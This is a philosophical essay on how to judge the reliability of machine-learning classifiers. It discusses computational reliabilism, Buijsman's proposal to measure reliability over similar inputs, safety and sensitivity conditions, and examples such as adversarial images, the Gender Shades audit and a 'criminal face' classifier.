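Suppose a random fault occurs in 1% of a classifier's runs and makes it choose between its two labels at random. In all other runs, the classifier is right. In 10,000 runs, about 100 faults will produce about 50 false outputs and 50 true ones. About 99.5% of the outputs are therefore true, including the 50 or so that were true by luck. Durán is right that these lucky successes don't lower the share of true outputs.

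But a lucky success can be evidence about reliability. An engineer who discovers one of the 50 lucky successes has found a fault that produces a false output half the time. If she had thought the classifier perfect, she should lower her estimate of its propensity to produce true outputs. So even on a frequency view, it is worth investigating how a true output came about.

The background classifier's successes are different because nothing goes wrong when it responds to water. Durán's reasoning seems to cover them too, because a true output isn't an error, however the classifier arrived at it. But his treatment of another classifier makes clear that he would not have to conclude that this one is reliable.

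### The classifier of "criminal" faces

In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to label faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". According to *Beyond transparency*, they used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The others showed people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted. The network scored 0.9540 on a measure called AUC, which Durán reads as about 95% of faces classified correctly. (Strictly, AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random face from the "criminal" group than to a random face from the other group, so the share of correct labels could be different.)

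As a control, Wu and Zhang also assigned the two labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which suggested that the original score didn't come from memorising the photographs. The score stayed high when they retrained every layer and changed the network's design. They concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", because the faces of people without convictions resembled each other more than the faces of people with convictions did.

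Durán judges the classifier unreliable. It scores well on the first type of indicator but has almost nothing on the second, since it uses no theory of crime and no concept of criminality beyond the two labels. He also notes that developers can produce a high score by choosing the data and settings carefully, and that Ptolemy's model made accurate predictions despite being fundamentally wrong about how the planets move. In his view, good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for justified belief.

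This is hard to square with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If 95% of the outputs are true, the classifier seems to satisfy it. There are several ways out:

1. Durán could deny that the score would hold up over an appropriate range of cases. He does doubt whether it would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs.
2. He could say that the labels are wrong. A photograph in the "criminal" group shows someone whom the police wanted or a court convicted, which isn't the same as someone who committed a crime. A classifier can match 95% of such labels without 95% of its outputs being true.
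3. He could make the indicators part of what reliability is. An algorithm without scientific support would then be unreliable even if its outputs were nearly always true.

The first two answers are compatible with the frequency view and cast doubt only on the 95% figure. The third is incompatible with that view, because it implies that two classifiers with the same propensity could differ in reliability. Durán's emphasis on missing theory suggests the third answer, but his definition suggests one of the first two. The third would probably also count against the background classifier, which uses no knowledge about birds. Computational reliabilists would then agree with Vandenburgh that users shouldn't trust that classifier on its own, though for a different reason.

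Statistics alone also give a reason to distrust the face classifier. Suppose it classifies 95% of people in each group correctly, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 belong to the "criminal" group. It correctly flags 95 of those 100, but also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Its accuracy is still 95%, but only 95 of the 590 "criminal" labels, or 16%, are correct. A reliabilist therefore doesn't need to appeal to theories of crime to say that the classifier is unreliable when it returns "criminal".

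### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys argued that even a very high proportion of true outputs might not be enough. Suppose a face-matching system has identified 9,999 suspects correctly and then picks out an innocent person. The error barely affects the proportion, but according to Durán, Humphreys held that such an egregious error means the system no longer provides a basis for knowledge. He called such errors "statistically insignificant but serious".

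Durán illustrates the problem with the rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a number for horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, so it had a good track record until it failed. But Ariane 5 flew differently from Ariane 4, so a propensity theorist can easily reply in this case that the software did not have a high propensity to succeed over the range of flights Ariane 5 was built for.

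The face-matching case is harder, because the system may really be right 9,999 times in 10,000. But a "serious" error could mean one with terrible consequences or one that is bizarre. Confusing two people who look alike can have terrible consequences without being surprising, and a bizarre error can be harmless. In Humphreys' own example of a bizarre error, Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Durán notes that Humphreys gave no test for telling serious errors from ordinary ones.

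Schmidt and Blatt suggest handling harmful errors by raising the standard for reliability as the moral stakes rise. Suppose a rescue robot reports that a room is free of radiation. Waiting for a second measurement causes one unit of harm, and entering a contaminated room causes 1,000. If the probability that the report is false is e, the expected harm of entering is 1,000e, so entering is better than waiting only if e is below 0.1%. A 1% error rate might be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but it is ten times too high here.

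This calculation still measures reliability by the error rate, and harm affects only how much weight each error gets. A reliabilist could even keep the definition of reliability unchanged and use the calculation to decide when to act. Either way, one false report doesn't cancel a good record, although it may show that people had given errors too little weight. The approach doesn't help with Roger's case, because his mistake harms nobody.

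### Strange errors

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) develop the idea behind Roger's mistake. They call an error *strange* if it results from a change to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if it would seem radically wrong to people who knew the truth. In a well-known example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly, and a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The altered photograph was an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to cause an error. Strange errors can also occur by accident, and researchers have collected unaltered photographs that cause standard networks to make equally wild mistakes.

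By this definition, the background classifier makes no errors that are clearly strange. People would call the background irrelevant, but an error can hardly be radical when there are only two labels and both are for birds. Rathkopf and Heinrichs make a similar point about medical classifiers that only report whether a disease is present.

They use strange errors to argue that an error count can't determine how well justified a belief is. In their example, an oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical system gets 990 right. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. On a simple reliabilist view, the system's answer is better justified because it has the better record. They object that people know roughly what mistakes human experts make, because they make similar ones themselves, but don't know what mistakes the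 system makes. People therefore need to consider the kind of errors the system makes as well as the number.

The example isn't ideal for this purpose, since a patient is either eligible for chemotherapy or not. It also matters that the system and the oncologist disagree. If their errors are independent, the system is right and the oncologist wrong in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05), while the oncologist is right and the system wrong in 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95). When they disagree, then, the system is right about 84% of the time (4.95/5.90), which is much lower than its overall rate of 99%. This calculation uses only how often each is right.

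A reliabilist can agree that the kind of error matters in other ways. Users can't easily guard against strange errors, because they can't tell from the input that the output needs checking. A strange error may also be a sign that the network relies on features that will fail more often elsewhere. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern the consequences of errors and how often they will occur in future. They don't show that an output is less likely to be true because the rare false ones are strange.

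Humphreys proposed adding to reliabilism a limit on how strange a model's errors can be. Suppose the scientific community agrees on a measure of how far apart two labels are, and let g(X) be the model's output for input X. The model is reliable only if g(X) is within some distance δ of the correct answer for every X. A bird classifier could then confuse two species of gull and still meet this condition, but it would fail if any input made it label a gull a lawnmower.

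This limit is stricter than safety in one respect, because it covers every possible input and not only those in nearby worlds. Rathkopf and Heinrichs raise two objections to it. Testers can examine only some of the possible inputs, so they can never know that the limit holds. For example, if strange errors occur on 0.03% of inputs, 10,000 random tests still have about a 5% chance of revealing none. The limit could also lead people to reject a model in favour of one that makes more errors but no strange ones, which would be a bad choice where accuracy matters most.

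### Running the classifier again

Durán tries to show that an algorithm with a good record can make a serious error and still count as reliable. He distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. He calls a random serious error epistemic bad luck, and argues that it gives no reason to withdraw the judgement that the algorithm is reliable. To tell random errors from systematic ones, he proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same serious error, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, so the error is probably systematic.

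This test works well for a hardware fault that corrupts a single calculation. Most image classifiers, however, are deterministic in ordinary use, so once trained they always give the same image the same label. The test would therefore class every error they make as systematic, even one on a single odd photograph with no counterpart elsewhere. It also isn't clear that two runs of such a classifier on the same image are independent in any useful sense.

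Durán requires only *similar* conditions, so a tester could change something between runs. What the result means depends on what she changes.

| Second run | If the error recurs | If the error disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, same network | The function itself gives the wrong label | A passing fault in the computation |
| Slightly different image, same network | The network fails on a group of similar images | The error may be peculiar to one image |
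| Same image, network retrained from a different random start | The data or the method probably causes it | The first training run may be to blame |

Changing the image is the most informative test for a user who wants to know whether a mistake is isolated. But this tests how the classifier behaves on nearby inputs, which is what defenders of safety consider. The test can also give conflicting results for strange errors. A tiny alteration to the panda photograph causes the label "gibbon", and removing it corrects the error. The error counts as systematic on the altered image because it recurs every time, but it may look like bad luck when similar images are tested.

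Even a systematic error doesn't make Durán call an algorithm unreliable straight away. He traces serious systematic errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing, and offers a remedy for each:

- An *inadequate* indicator holds only under certain conditions. A face-matching system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Users should suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the original conditions return or developers extend the method.
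- An *incorrect* indicator should give way to a better one when it becomes available. Durán would have Wu and Zhang replace their measurements of facial features with factors drawn from theories of crime.
- For a *missing* indicator, he relies on debate in the relevant community. The drug-monitoring system NarxCare flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions appeared under her name. Physicians could have caught this by checking her medical history.

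The first remedy is sensible as long as users can recognise the conditions without already knowing the right answer, as when a border guard can see that someone is wearing a mask. Without that restriction, anyone could call a bad classifier reliable except where it fails. Strange errors are a problem for this remedy too, because people can't see what causes them and so can't state the conditions to avoid.

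### Criticism of computational reliabilism

Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think that it assigns reliability to the wrong thing. Its standard definition assesses the computation, whereas the theory is about justified belief, and beliefs also depend on how people interpret outputs. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. (In a footnote to his 2025 article, Durán says that the process includes the wider setting in which people design and use the algorithm, but as Schmidt and Blatt note, he doesn't develop the point.)

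Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often outputs must be true, which is why they take the stakes into account. And they doubt that ordinary users can assess the indicators. A police officer with a rescue robot can't evaluate the work of perhaps hundreds of developers, so she needs independent certifiers to do it. Schmidt and Blatt would have developers give the certifiers a description of the main components, the design choices and the problems they foresee. They draw on Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), which argues that an assessor needs some idea of where errors could come from. Computational reliabilism was meant to justify outputs without looking inside the algorithm, and this criticism suggests that it can do so only in part.

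A more basic complaint is that the theory doesn't adequately explain how its indicators make an algorithm reliable. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) presents a reliabilist framework that is compatible with computational reliabilism but puts more emphasis on this question. It also treats reliability in use as a separate matter, which it says computational reliabilism does not. The complaint seems fair, because in *Beyond transparency* Durán declines to discuss how indicators confer reliability and leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. This makes it hard to predict how he would judge a new case, such as a highly accurate classifier that has little theory behind it and that its community has only begun to debate.

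Some recent work makes a weaker claim for the theory. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to teams of people and AI systems, and says that a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons, which better evidence can override, to use its outputs in action and further deliberation. A birdwatcher who takes the label "gull" as a reason to look more closely at the bill uses the classifier this way. She doesn't trust it in Vandenburgh's sense, so his argument gives her no reason to stop using it.

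## The view that reliability should be measured over similar inputs

To judge a classifier by its propensity, a reliabilist has to choose a range of cases. The usual range includes every case that falls under the process. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues for a much smaller range that varies with the output.

His example is a user who reads a classifier's label for a photograph she can't see. She believes the label, and all she knows about the classifier is that developers tested it and found it accurate. The argument runs as follows:

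1. Over all possible inputs, nearly every classifier is unreliable.
2. Some of these classifiers still give their users justified beliefs.
3. A belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it.
4. So reliability must depend on how well a classifier does over some smaller range of inputs.

Premise 3 is process reliabilism. Buijsman gives three reasons for premise 1. First, most possible inputs are nonsense. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, about 10^236, and nearly all of them look like static. A classifier whose only labels are the ten digits will classify each of them as a digit. Second, classifiers get many realistic images wrong. Third, distribution shift can make a reliable classifier unreliable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a sudden purchase of garden equipment stopped being a useful sign of fraud.

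To support premise 2, he cites the image classifiers in self-driving cars, which do rather well on motorways, and simple programs that predict the prices of familiar types of house better than people do.

The argument so far still allows reliability to be measured over one wide range of inputs, the deployment distribution. This measure weights inputs by how likely they are, so static, which almost never turns up in use, hardly affects the score. Buijsman therefore needs a separate reason not to weight inputs this way, and he finds it in an audit of programs that classify faces.

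### Rotated vehicles

His main evidence about realistic images comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn, Li and colleagues. They bought 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items, such as traffic lights, and used graphics software to render them against a plain background. They tested Inception-v3, a Google network that correctly labels about 77% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the network was right 83% of the time, so the artificial images were no harder for it than photographs.

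Then they placed each object at random positions and angles. For the median object, only 3.09% of the labels were correct, which is the source of the claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. In some cases, a turn of eight to ten degrees caused an error. Further training on the misclassified poses didn't help much with other objects of the same kinds.

The 97% depends heavily on how the poses were sampled. Every angle was equally likely, so an upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one. Objects could also be far from the camera, and the network did better when they were close. Cars on the road won't encounter these poses in the same proportions, but the sampling suits Buijsman's purpose because premise 1 is about what happens when one counts every possible pose.

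The figure is out of date, since Inception-v3 is an old network. In 2022, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* still argued that adding training images would not easily solve the problem, because collecting enough photographs of objects in odd poses is impractical. Ollikka (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that newer image networks and most of the large vision-language models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, were still brittle, with Gemini 1.5 the exception. People did better overall, but their performance fell to the networks' level when they saw each image only briefly. Those models are now old too, so applying premise 1 to realistic images today would require newer tests. The premise needs no test for static, because every label is false unless one of them is "nonsense".

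### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial programs that label a face "female" or "male". They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and grouped them by sex and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They ran the tests in the spring of 2017, with these error rates:

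| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The largest gap, 34.4 percentage points, is between darker women and lighter men in IBM's program. Buijsman summarises the audit as showing high accuracy for white men, slightly lower accuracy for white women and much lower accuracy for everyone else. That is roughly right for IBM, but Face++ made its fewest errors on darker men.

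These gaps soon shrank. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They found that error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

More recent results are mixed. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on two collections of faces. Seven of the eight accuracy scores for gender were between 94% and 99%, and on the first collection no model's scores for women and men differed by more than five points. The eighth score was 48.8%, from a model that had scored 95.4% on the other collection. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a gender classifier called InsightFace correctly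 labelled only 12.3% of one set of computer-generated "unhappy" women, but did far better on men. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) found gender biases that ran in opposite directions in different families of models. Buijsman's argument requires only that a classifier can be accurate on one kind of face and poor on another, and these results show that this still happens.

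### The generality problem

Any single use of a classifier belongs to many types of process. Someone who believes IBM's label for a lighter-skinned man is trusting a computer, trusting IBM's program, and trusting that program about a lighter-skinned man. The reliability of the process depends on which description is used, since on the audit photographs IBM's program was right 87.9% of the time overall and 99.7% of the time about lighter-skinned men. Reliabilists have to say which type counts, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

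A reliabilist could resist Buijsman's conclusion by still measuring reliability over every instance of a process but choosing a narrower process, such as believing this program's outputs about lighter-skinned men. Buijsman admits that this would work in theory, but he goes through the main accounts of process types and argues that no acceptable one picks out such narrow processes.

Most of them sort processes by what happens in the believer's mind. Juan Comesaña sorts processes by the belief and the evidence for it, and here the evidence is always that the program gave a certain label. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson use the descriptions that ordinary people converge on. In Jönsson's experiments, people said that someone saw or heard something and seldom mentioned the conditions, so they would probably say that the user believes the label because the computer gave it. Jack Lyons looks at the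 steps of the process and whatever affects how they run. The face in the photograph doesn't affect how the user forms her belief, because she can't see it.

James Beebe's account gives narrow types because it divides a process by any factor that makes a statistical difference to how often it yields truths. But this rule keeps requiring further divisions. Lyons describes someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them. The method is right for 2 × 2 but wrong in nearly every other case. It does slightly better if the numbers are below a million, better again if they are below ten, and perfectly if they are both 2. Beebe's rule eventually puts each true belief in a perfectly reliable type and each false belief in a completely unreliable one, so a belief counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

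This reply works well for a user who gets only a label, but less well for one who also knows something about the input, such as that the photograph is a clear frontal view. Her evidence is different, so Comesaña's account allows a narrower type. His account also gives each label its own type, which anticipates part of Buijsman's own proposal.

The multiplication example also threatens Buijsman's view. If the range of inputs shrinks to a single input, a classifier is either 100% or 0% reliable on that input. He responds that the range must have some minimum size, and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the process succeeds.

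### Barns, birds and normal conditions

Some reliabilists want to measure reliability over a wider range of cases than usual. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine two people in a region full of fake barns, where all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns and many buildings of other colours are only facades. Athena has long experience of barns and mistakes many of the facades for real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn.

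Fortuna is nearly always right in this region and Athena is often wrong, yet only Athena's beliefs seem justified. Henderson and Horgan conclude that the right test is *transglobal* reliability, which means reliability across a wide range of possible worlds, rather than reliability in the immediate surroundings. Athena's way of recognising barns would work in most of those worlds, while Fortuna's would fail wherever people paint their barns red.

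Buijsman follows a reply by Peter Graham. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak alone. This method works where they live and would fail in many other worlds, but it still seems a perfectly good way for them to perceive a mate. Graham thinks the problem with Fortuna is that her success is an accident. If he is right, we can require that reliability not be accidental without requiring it in distant worlds.

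Graham's own account measures reliability in *normal conditions*, those in which a process acquired the function of producing true beliefs. For eyesight, these are conditions like the ones in which it evolved. Buijsman looks for an equivalent for classifiers and is unhappy with each option:

- *Conditions like the training data.* Developers can easily leave out perfectly normal cases. Researchers have found, for example, that a few strips of tape made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit.
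- *The conditions that the designers intended.* Designers can be too ambitious, or not ambitious enough. The language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at tasks that its designers probably never had in mind, and that hardly makes it wrong to rely on it for them.
- *Conditions that are normal in the everyday sense.* Nearly all the faces in the Gender Shades audit were normal, but the programs did very well on some and badly on others.

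He uses the same audit to argue against measuring reliability over the inputs that a process could easily receive in nearby worlds. IBM's program could easily have received any of the 1,270 faces, so its reliability would be 87.9% whether the face at hand belonged to a lighter man or a darker woman. A 90% threshold for reliability would leave nobody justified in believing any of its labels, even for lighter men, where it erred three times in a thousand. If the threshold were 85%, everyone would be justified in believing all of them, even for darker women, where it erred one time in three. Neither result is attractive, but the example shows only that the range of inputs should depend on what the input at hand is like. A range could do that and still give more weight to the inputs that turn up more often.

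### Similar content and similar input

Buijsman limits his own range by both output and input. To assess the label "hammer", he would count the inputs that the classifier labels "hammer" and those that show a hammer but get another label. He cites 2021 work by Wong and colleagues, which found that image classifiers recognise teapots, cats and hammers well but screens and printers badly, a difference that an average over all labels would hide.

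It is debatable whether the missed hammers belong in the count. Suppose a classifier labels 50 photographs "hammer", is right about 45 of them, and misses another 15 hammers. Buijsman's range then contains 65 cases, and 69% of the outputs are true, even though 90% of the "hammer" labels are true. The misses show that the classifier is mediocre at detecting hammers. But a user who has just received the label "hammer" knows that she isn't in one of those 15 cases.

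The limit on inputs is a distance. Buijsman doesn't commit himself to a formula, but gives as an example one that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017. If x and x′ are two inputs described by the same variables k, then

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, a measure of how far its values usually lie from the middle one. Dividing by it prevents variables with large numbers from swamping the rest. Suppose that in a set of loan applications this deviation is 10 years for age and £15,000 for income. Two applicants who differ by 5 years and £15,000 are then at a distance of 5/10 + 15,000/15,000 = 1.5. In a photograph, the variables are the pixels.

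The range consists of the inputs within some maximum distance of the actual one, except implausible ones such as a face with three eyes. A label is then as reliable as the program is about similar people, so a label for a lighter-skinned man can differ in reliability from one for a darker-skinned woman.

The background classifier is less straightforward. Suppose it correctly labels a gull on water "gull". The distance determines which other photographs are in the range, but not how much each one counts. We could weight photographs by how often they occur among the original 1,000, or count each combination of bird and background once. Either way, we exclude warblers on land, because they aren't gulls and the classifier doesn't label them "gull".

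| Photographs in the range | Counted as often as they occur | Each combination counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Same background only | 475 of 500 (95%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Either background | 475 of 525 (90%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Buijsman says that his measure of similarity ignores how people use the process, which favours the right-hand column. But he also says that the measure should focus on plausible or probable changes to the input, and probable changes favour the left-hand column. His proposal doesn't settle whether the background classifier is reliable until he chooses between these two descriptions of the measure.

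### How the proposal differs from safety

Buijsman compares his range with Williamson's version of safety, since both cover cases close to the actual one. But he allows some errors among those cases because he is analysing justification, and he expects knowledge to require more.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 similar photographs "gull" and is right about 97. If all 100 count as close to each other, none of the 97 true labels is safe in the strict sense. But if a process counts as reliable when at least 90% of its labels are true, then a reliable process produced all 100 labels, including the three false ones. Buijsman also suspects we would want a wider range for justification than for safety, which would bring in more errors but make each one matter less.

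Safety and Buijsman's view also treat likelihood differently. Suppose a museum uses a bird classifier only to sort photographs of its stuffed gulls. No warbler could easily turn up there, so on most versions of safety the classifier's mistakes about warblers are too remote to matter. For Buijsman, a photograph of a warbler in the same pose is a similar input wherever the classifier is used, so a mistake about it counts. His verdict therefore stays the same if the museum lends its classifier to a nature reserve. However, the museum may have to call a classifier unreliable even though it makes no mistakes there.

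### How wide should the range be?

A simple case shows how much depends on the width. Suppose a classifier recognises a bus when it tilts by up to 30 degrees to either side and never when it tilts further. For a photograph of an upright bus, the share of correct labels is:

| Tilts in the range | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Up to 15° either way | 100% |
| Up to 30° either way | 100% |
| Up to 60° either way | 50% |
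| All tilts | 17% |

With a threshold of 90%, the classifier stops being reliable about this bus once the range extends beyond about 33 degrees. If the bus in the photograph tilts by 25 degrees, even the narrowest range covers tilts from 10 to 40 degrees, and the classifier is correct for only two thirds of that range.

Buijsman sets limits on the range of similar inputs but doesn't give its exact size. The range must be wide enough to show that someone who adds when they should multiply is unreliable, but narrow enough that we don't judge a young bird's ability to recognise its parents by its reaction to cardboard cutouts in a laboratory. The bird looks for a red spot on the parent's beak. Buijsman thinks the range should include beaks of slightly different shapes and beaks in different light, but not beaks with spots of another colour, because the bird relies on the spot being red.

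That last reason would also make Fortuna reliable. She relies on yellow, so by the same reasoning we should consider only yellow buildings. Yet Buijsman counts her as unreliable, because changing the colour of a barn is a small change and so her range includes barns of other colours. The difference between the two cases must be plausibility, since barns do come in other colours but the beaks of these birds don't have green spots. But this is a fact about the surroundings, which the measure of similarity was supposed to ignore.

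Athena's case raises the same problem. From the front, a good facade looks just like a barn, so the distance between them as inputs is zero. If likelihood played no part, the range of every belief about a barn would include facades, even for people who live nowhere near any. Buijsman instead says that Athena lacks justification only if the region of fake barns is large and varied enough to fill the range, so in a small region she keeps it. This verdict seems sensible, but he can reach it only by taking account of how many facades there are.

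### Reliability by accident

Buijsman adds that reliability over the range must not be accidental. He takes this condition from Graham and leaves a full account of it to future work. Roughly, natural selection, learning or training must have calibrated the process to inputs of this kind. In his view, a gender classifier's success with white men is not accidental because the classifier was trained mostly on their faces.

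This explanation is a guess for the programs in Gender Shades, since Buolamwini and Gebru note that none of the companies described its training data. The guess is reasonable, because Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two standard collections of faces had lighter skin, and *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) traces much of the persistent disparity between groups to the data behind the models. But it doesn't obviously explain why Face++ did so well on darker men.

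A bigger difficulty is that calibration is too easy to achieve. Training fitted the background classifier to photographs in which most of the birds on water were gulls, so its success with gulls on water isn't an accident in this sense. Fortuna learned from experience too, though only from one barn. Buijsman could say that one example is too few, but then he would have to say how many are enough. Or he could say that being yellow has nothing to do with being a barn. That seems closer to what is wrong with Fortuna's method, but the same objection would apply to the background classifier, and it would bring his view much nearer to Vandenburgh's, on which it matters whether the classifier uses the right features.

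GPT-3 is also a difficult case here, because Buijsman wants users to be justified in relying on it for tasks that its designers didn't foresee. For that, its success at those tasks must not be accidental, and an account of calibration would have to explain why it isn't.

### A classifier that consults its training examples

In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) built a practical method similar to Buijsman's proposal. They object that average accuracy is a poor reason to rely on any particular output. Their program takes the label from an ordinary trained network, then looks for support in training examples within a distance ε of the new input. It can measure this distance between the inputs themselves or at a later layer, one of the stages in which a network transforms its input. In practice, they recommend combining an early layer with a late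 one.

The program then compares the network's label with the correct labels of the neighbours it has found:

| Neighbours | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All have the network's label | "I know" |
| Some have the network's label and some have others | "I may know" |
| None has the network's label, or a chosen layer has no neighbours | "I don't know" |

Choosing ε raises the question of width again. If ε is close to zero, there are no neighbours and every verdict is "I don't know", while if ε is huge, the neighbours include every label and every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the value that gives the largest share of "I know" verdicts on a separate set of examples. This rule is workable, but the width that produces the most "I know" verdicts needn't be the width that justification requires.

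They tested the method on several datasets. On handwritten digits, the network was right 96.0% of the time. The program returned "I know" for 59% of the test images, and the network classified about 99.7% of these and 90.7% of the others correctly. On German traffic signs, the network was right 97.4% of the time. The program returned "I know" for 49% of the signs, and the network classified 99.9% of these and 95.0% of the others correctly. The "I know" verdicts were thus very trustworthy, but the program did not return them for about half of the traffic signs, even though the network classified nearly all of those correctly too.

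The method was most useful on adversarial examples. A simpler rule, which accepts an output whenever the network's confidence is high, accepted the output for 85% of the altered digits, and only 2.6% of those outputs were correct. The neighbour search accepted none of them. With altered traffic signs, the neighbour search accepted 14% of the outputs, nearly all of them wrong, while the simpler rule accepted 63%.

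An "I know" verdict requires all the neighbours to agree, so it is closer to strict safety than to Buijsman's requirement that a high share of outputs be true. But the neighbours are examples that developers happened to collect, and there may be few of them. Virani and colleagues also warn that searching for neighbours is slow for large networks. The greatest difficulty is that inputs can be close in pixels, or in the early layers, without being similar in meaning.

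The method could expose the background classifier's unreliability, but only with enough neighbours and some warblers on water in the training data. Suppose the search measures distance at a layer that registers only water or land. The neighbours of a bird on water are then a random selection of the training photographs with water in them, and 95% of those photographs show gulls. With 10 neighbours, there is a 60% chance that all of them are gulls and the verdict is "I know". With 100, the chance is about 0.6%, so the verdict is almost certain to be "I may know", which is the right warning. If the training data included no warblers on water, every neighbour would be a gull, and the program would return "I know" with the label "gull" for a warbler on water.

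## Whether errors that never happen can count against a classifier

Suppose the background classifier labels 950 of its 1,000 bird photographs correctly, and its owner then retires it. Anyone who requires outputs to be safe can still mark down all 950 correct labels because of false ones the classifier never gave. A natural objection is that an evaluation should concern what the classifier did. If a tennis umpire correctly calls a ball out, the call is no worse because he would have got a slightly different shot wrong. On this view, the classifier's 50 actual mistakes should count against it because they misled people, but the mistakes it would have made if warblers had landed on the water should not, because they misled nobody.

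Someone who raises this objection can agree with Mishra that failing a test on altered photographs matters when it gives a reason to expect real mistakes later. But she denies that the failure matters in itself, even when no such mistake will ever occur. She also worries that a critic who may count errors that never happen can find as many as he likes, since every classifier would go wrong on some inputs.

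### Piller on wanting the truth

Piller's case against safety starts from the desire for truth, which is a desire for one's beliefs to match the world. There are two ways of wanting a match. Someone pairing socks can start with either sock, but someone buying shoes takes her feet as given and looks for shoes that fit. Piller thinks wanting the truth is like buying shoes, because an inquirer takes the world as given and wants beliefs that fit it. An inquirer who believes that someone in his department owns a Ford could make this true by buying one himself, but that would be cheating.

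The safety condition, by contrast, takes the belief as given and requires the world to match it wherever the person still holds it. Piller imagines waking up on his wedding day and seeing from his watch that it is ten to nine, ten minutes before the wedding. He badly wants to know the time, and shouts to a passer-by to check. But he doesn't want it to be ten to nine, either in the actual world or in a nearby one where he put on black socks instead of grey. He concludes that wanting to know something doesn't involve wanting one's belief to be safely true, and that safety therefore has no place in epistemology.

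This conclusion seems too quick. In a footnote, Piller quotes a remark of Sosa's from 2001 that already contains a reply. To want a belief to be safe is to want that one would hold it only if it were true, and a person can want that without wanting the belief to be true. A patient waiting for a biopsy result hopes not to hear "malignant", but she does want the classifier to return "malignant" only when there is a tumour. It is hard to see why this isn't an interest in truth. (Piller's complaint is that Sosa still went on to define safety as a property of a belief with a particular content.)

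Piller has a better argument, which carries over directly to classifiers. He imagines that his brother feels insulted only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. The brother is right whenever he thinks someone has insulted him, so those beliefs are safe, but he misses every subtler insult. A bird classifier can have the same fault. Here are its labels for 100 photographs that a camera could easily have taken instead of the actual one:

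| | Labelled "gull" | Labelled "warbler" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 gulls | 30 | 30 |
| 40 warblers | 0 | 40 |

Every "gull" label is correct, so a "gull" output is safe even on the strict version of the condition. But the classifier is wrong about 30 of the 100 photographs, so someone who wants to know which bird is there could easily have ended up with a false label.

Engineers distinguish between precision, the share of "gull" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of gulls that get the label. Safety resembles precision over nearby cases, and Piller argues that an inquirer needs recall as well. This seems right for someone choosing a classifier, but it is less clear for someone who has already received the label "gull", since she knows she isn't looking at one of the 30 mislabelled gulls.

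Piller rejects safety, but he still thinks merely possible errors can matter. He explains sensitivity to the relevant distinctions by what people would believe in other circumstances. On one version, a sensitive person gets the answer right in all or most close worlds, whichever answer is correct there. On the version he prefers, she has an ability to tell things apart in conditions that are normal for using it. Usain Bolt, for example, has the ability to run very fast, even though he can't do it under water. If photographs of warblers on water are normal conditions for a bird classifier, then the background classifier lacks the relevant ability, even if no one ever takes such a photograph.

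### Knowledge despite danger

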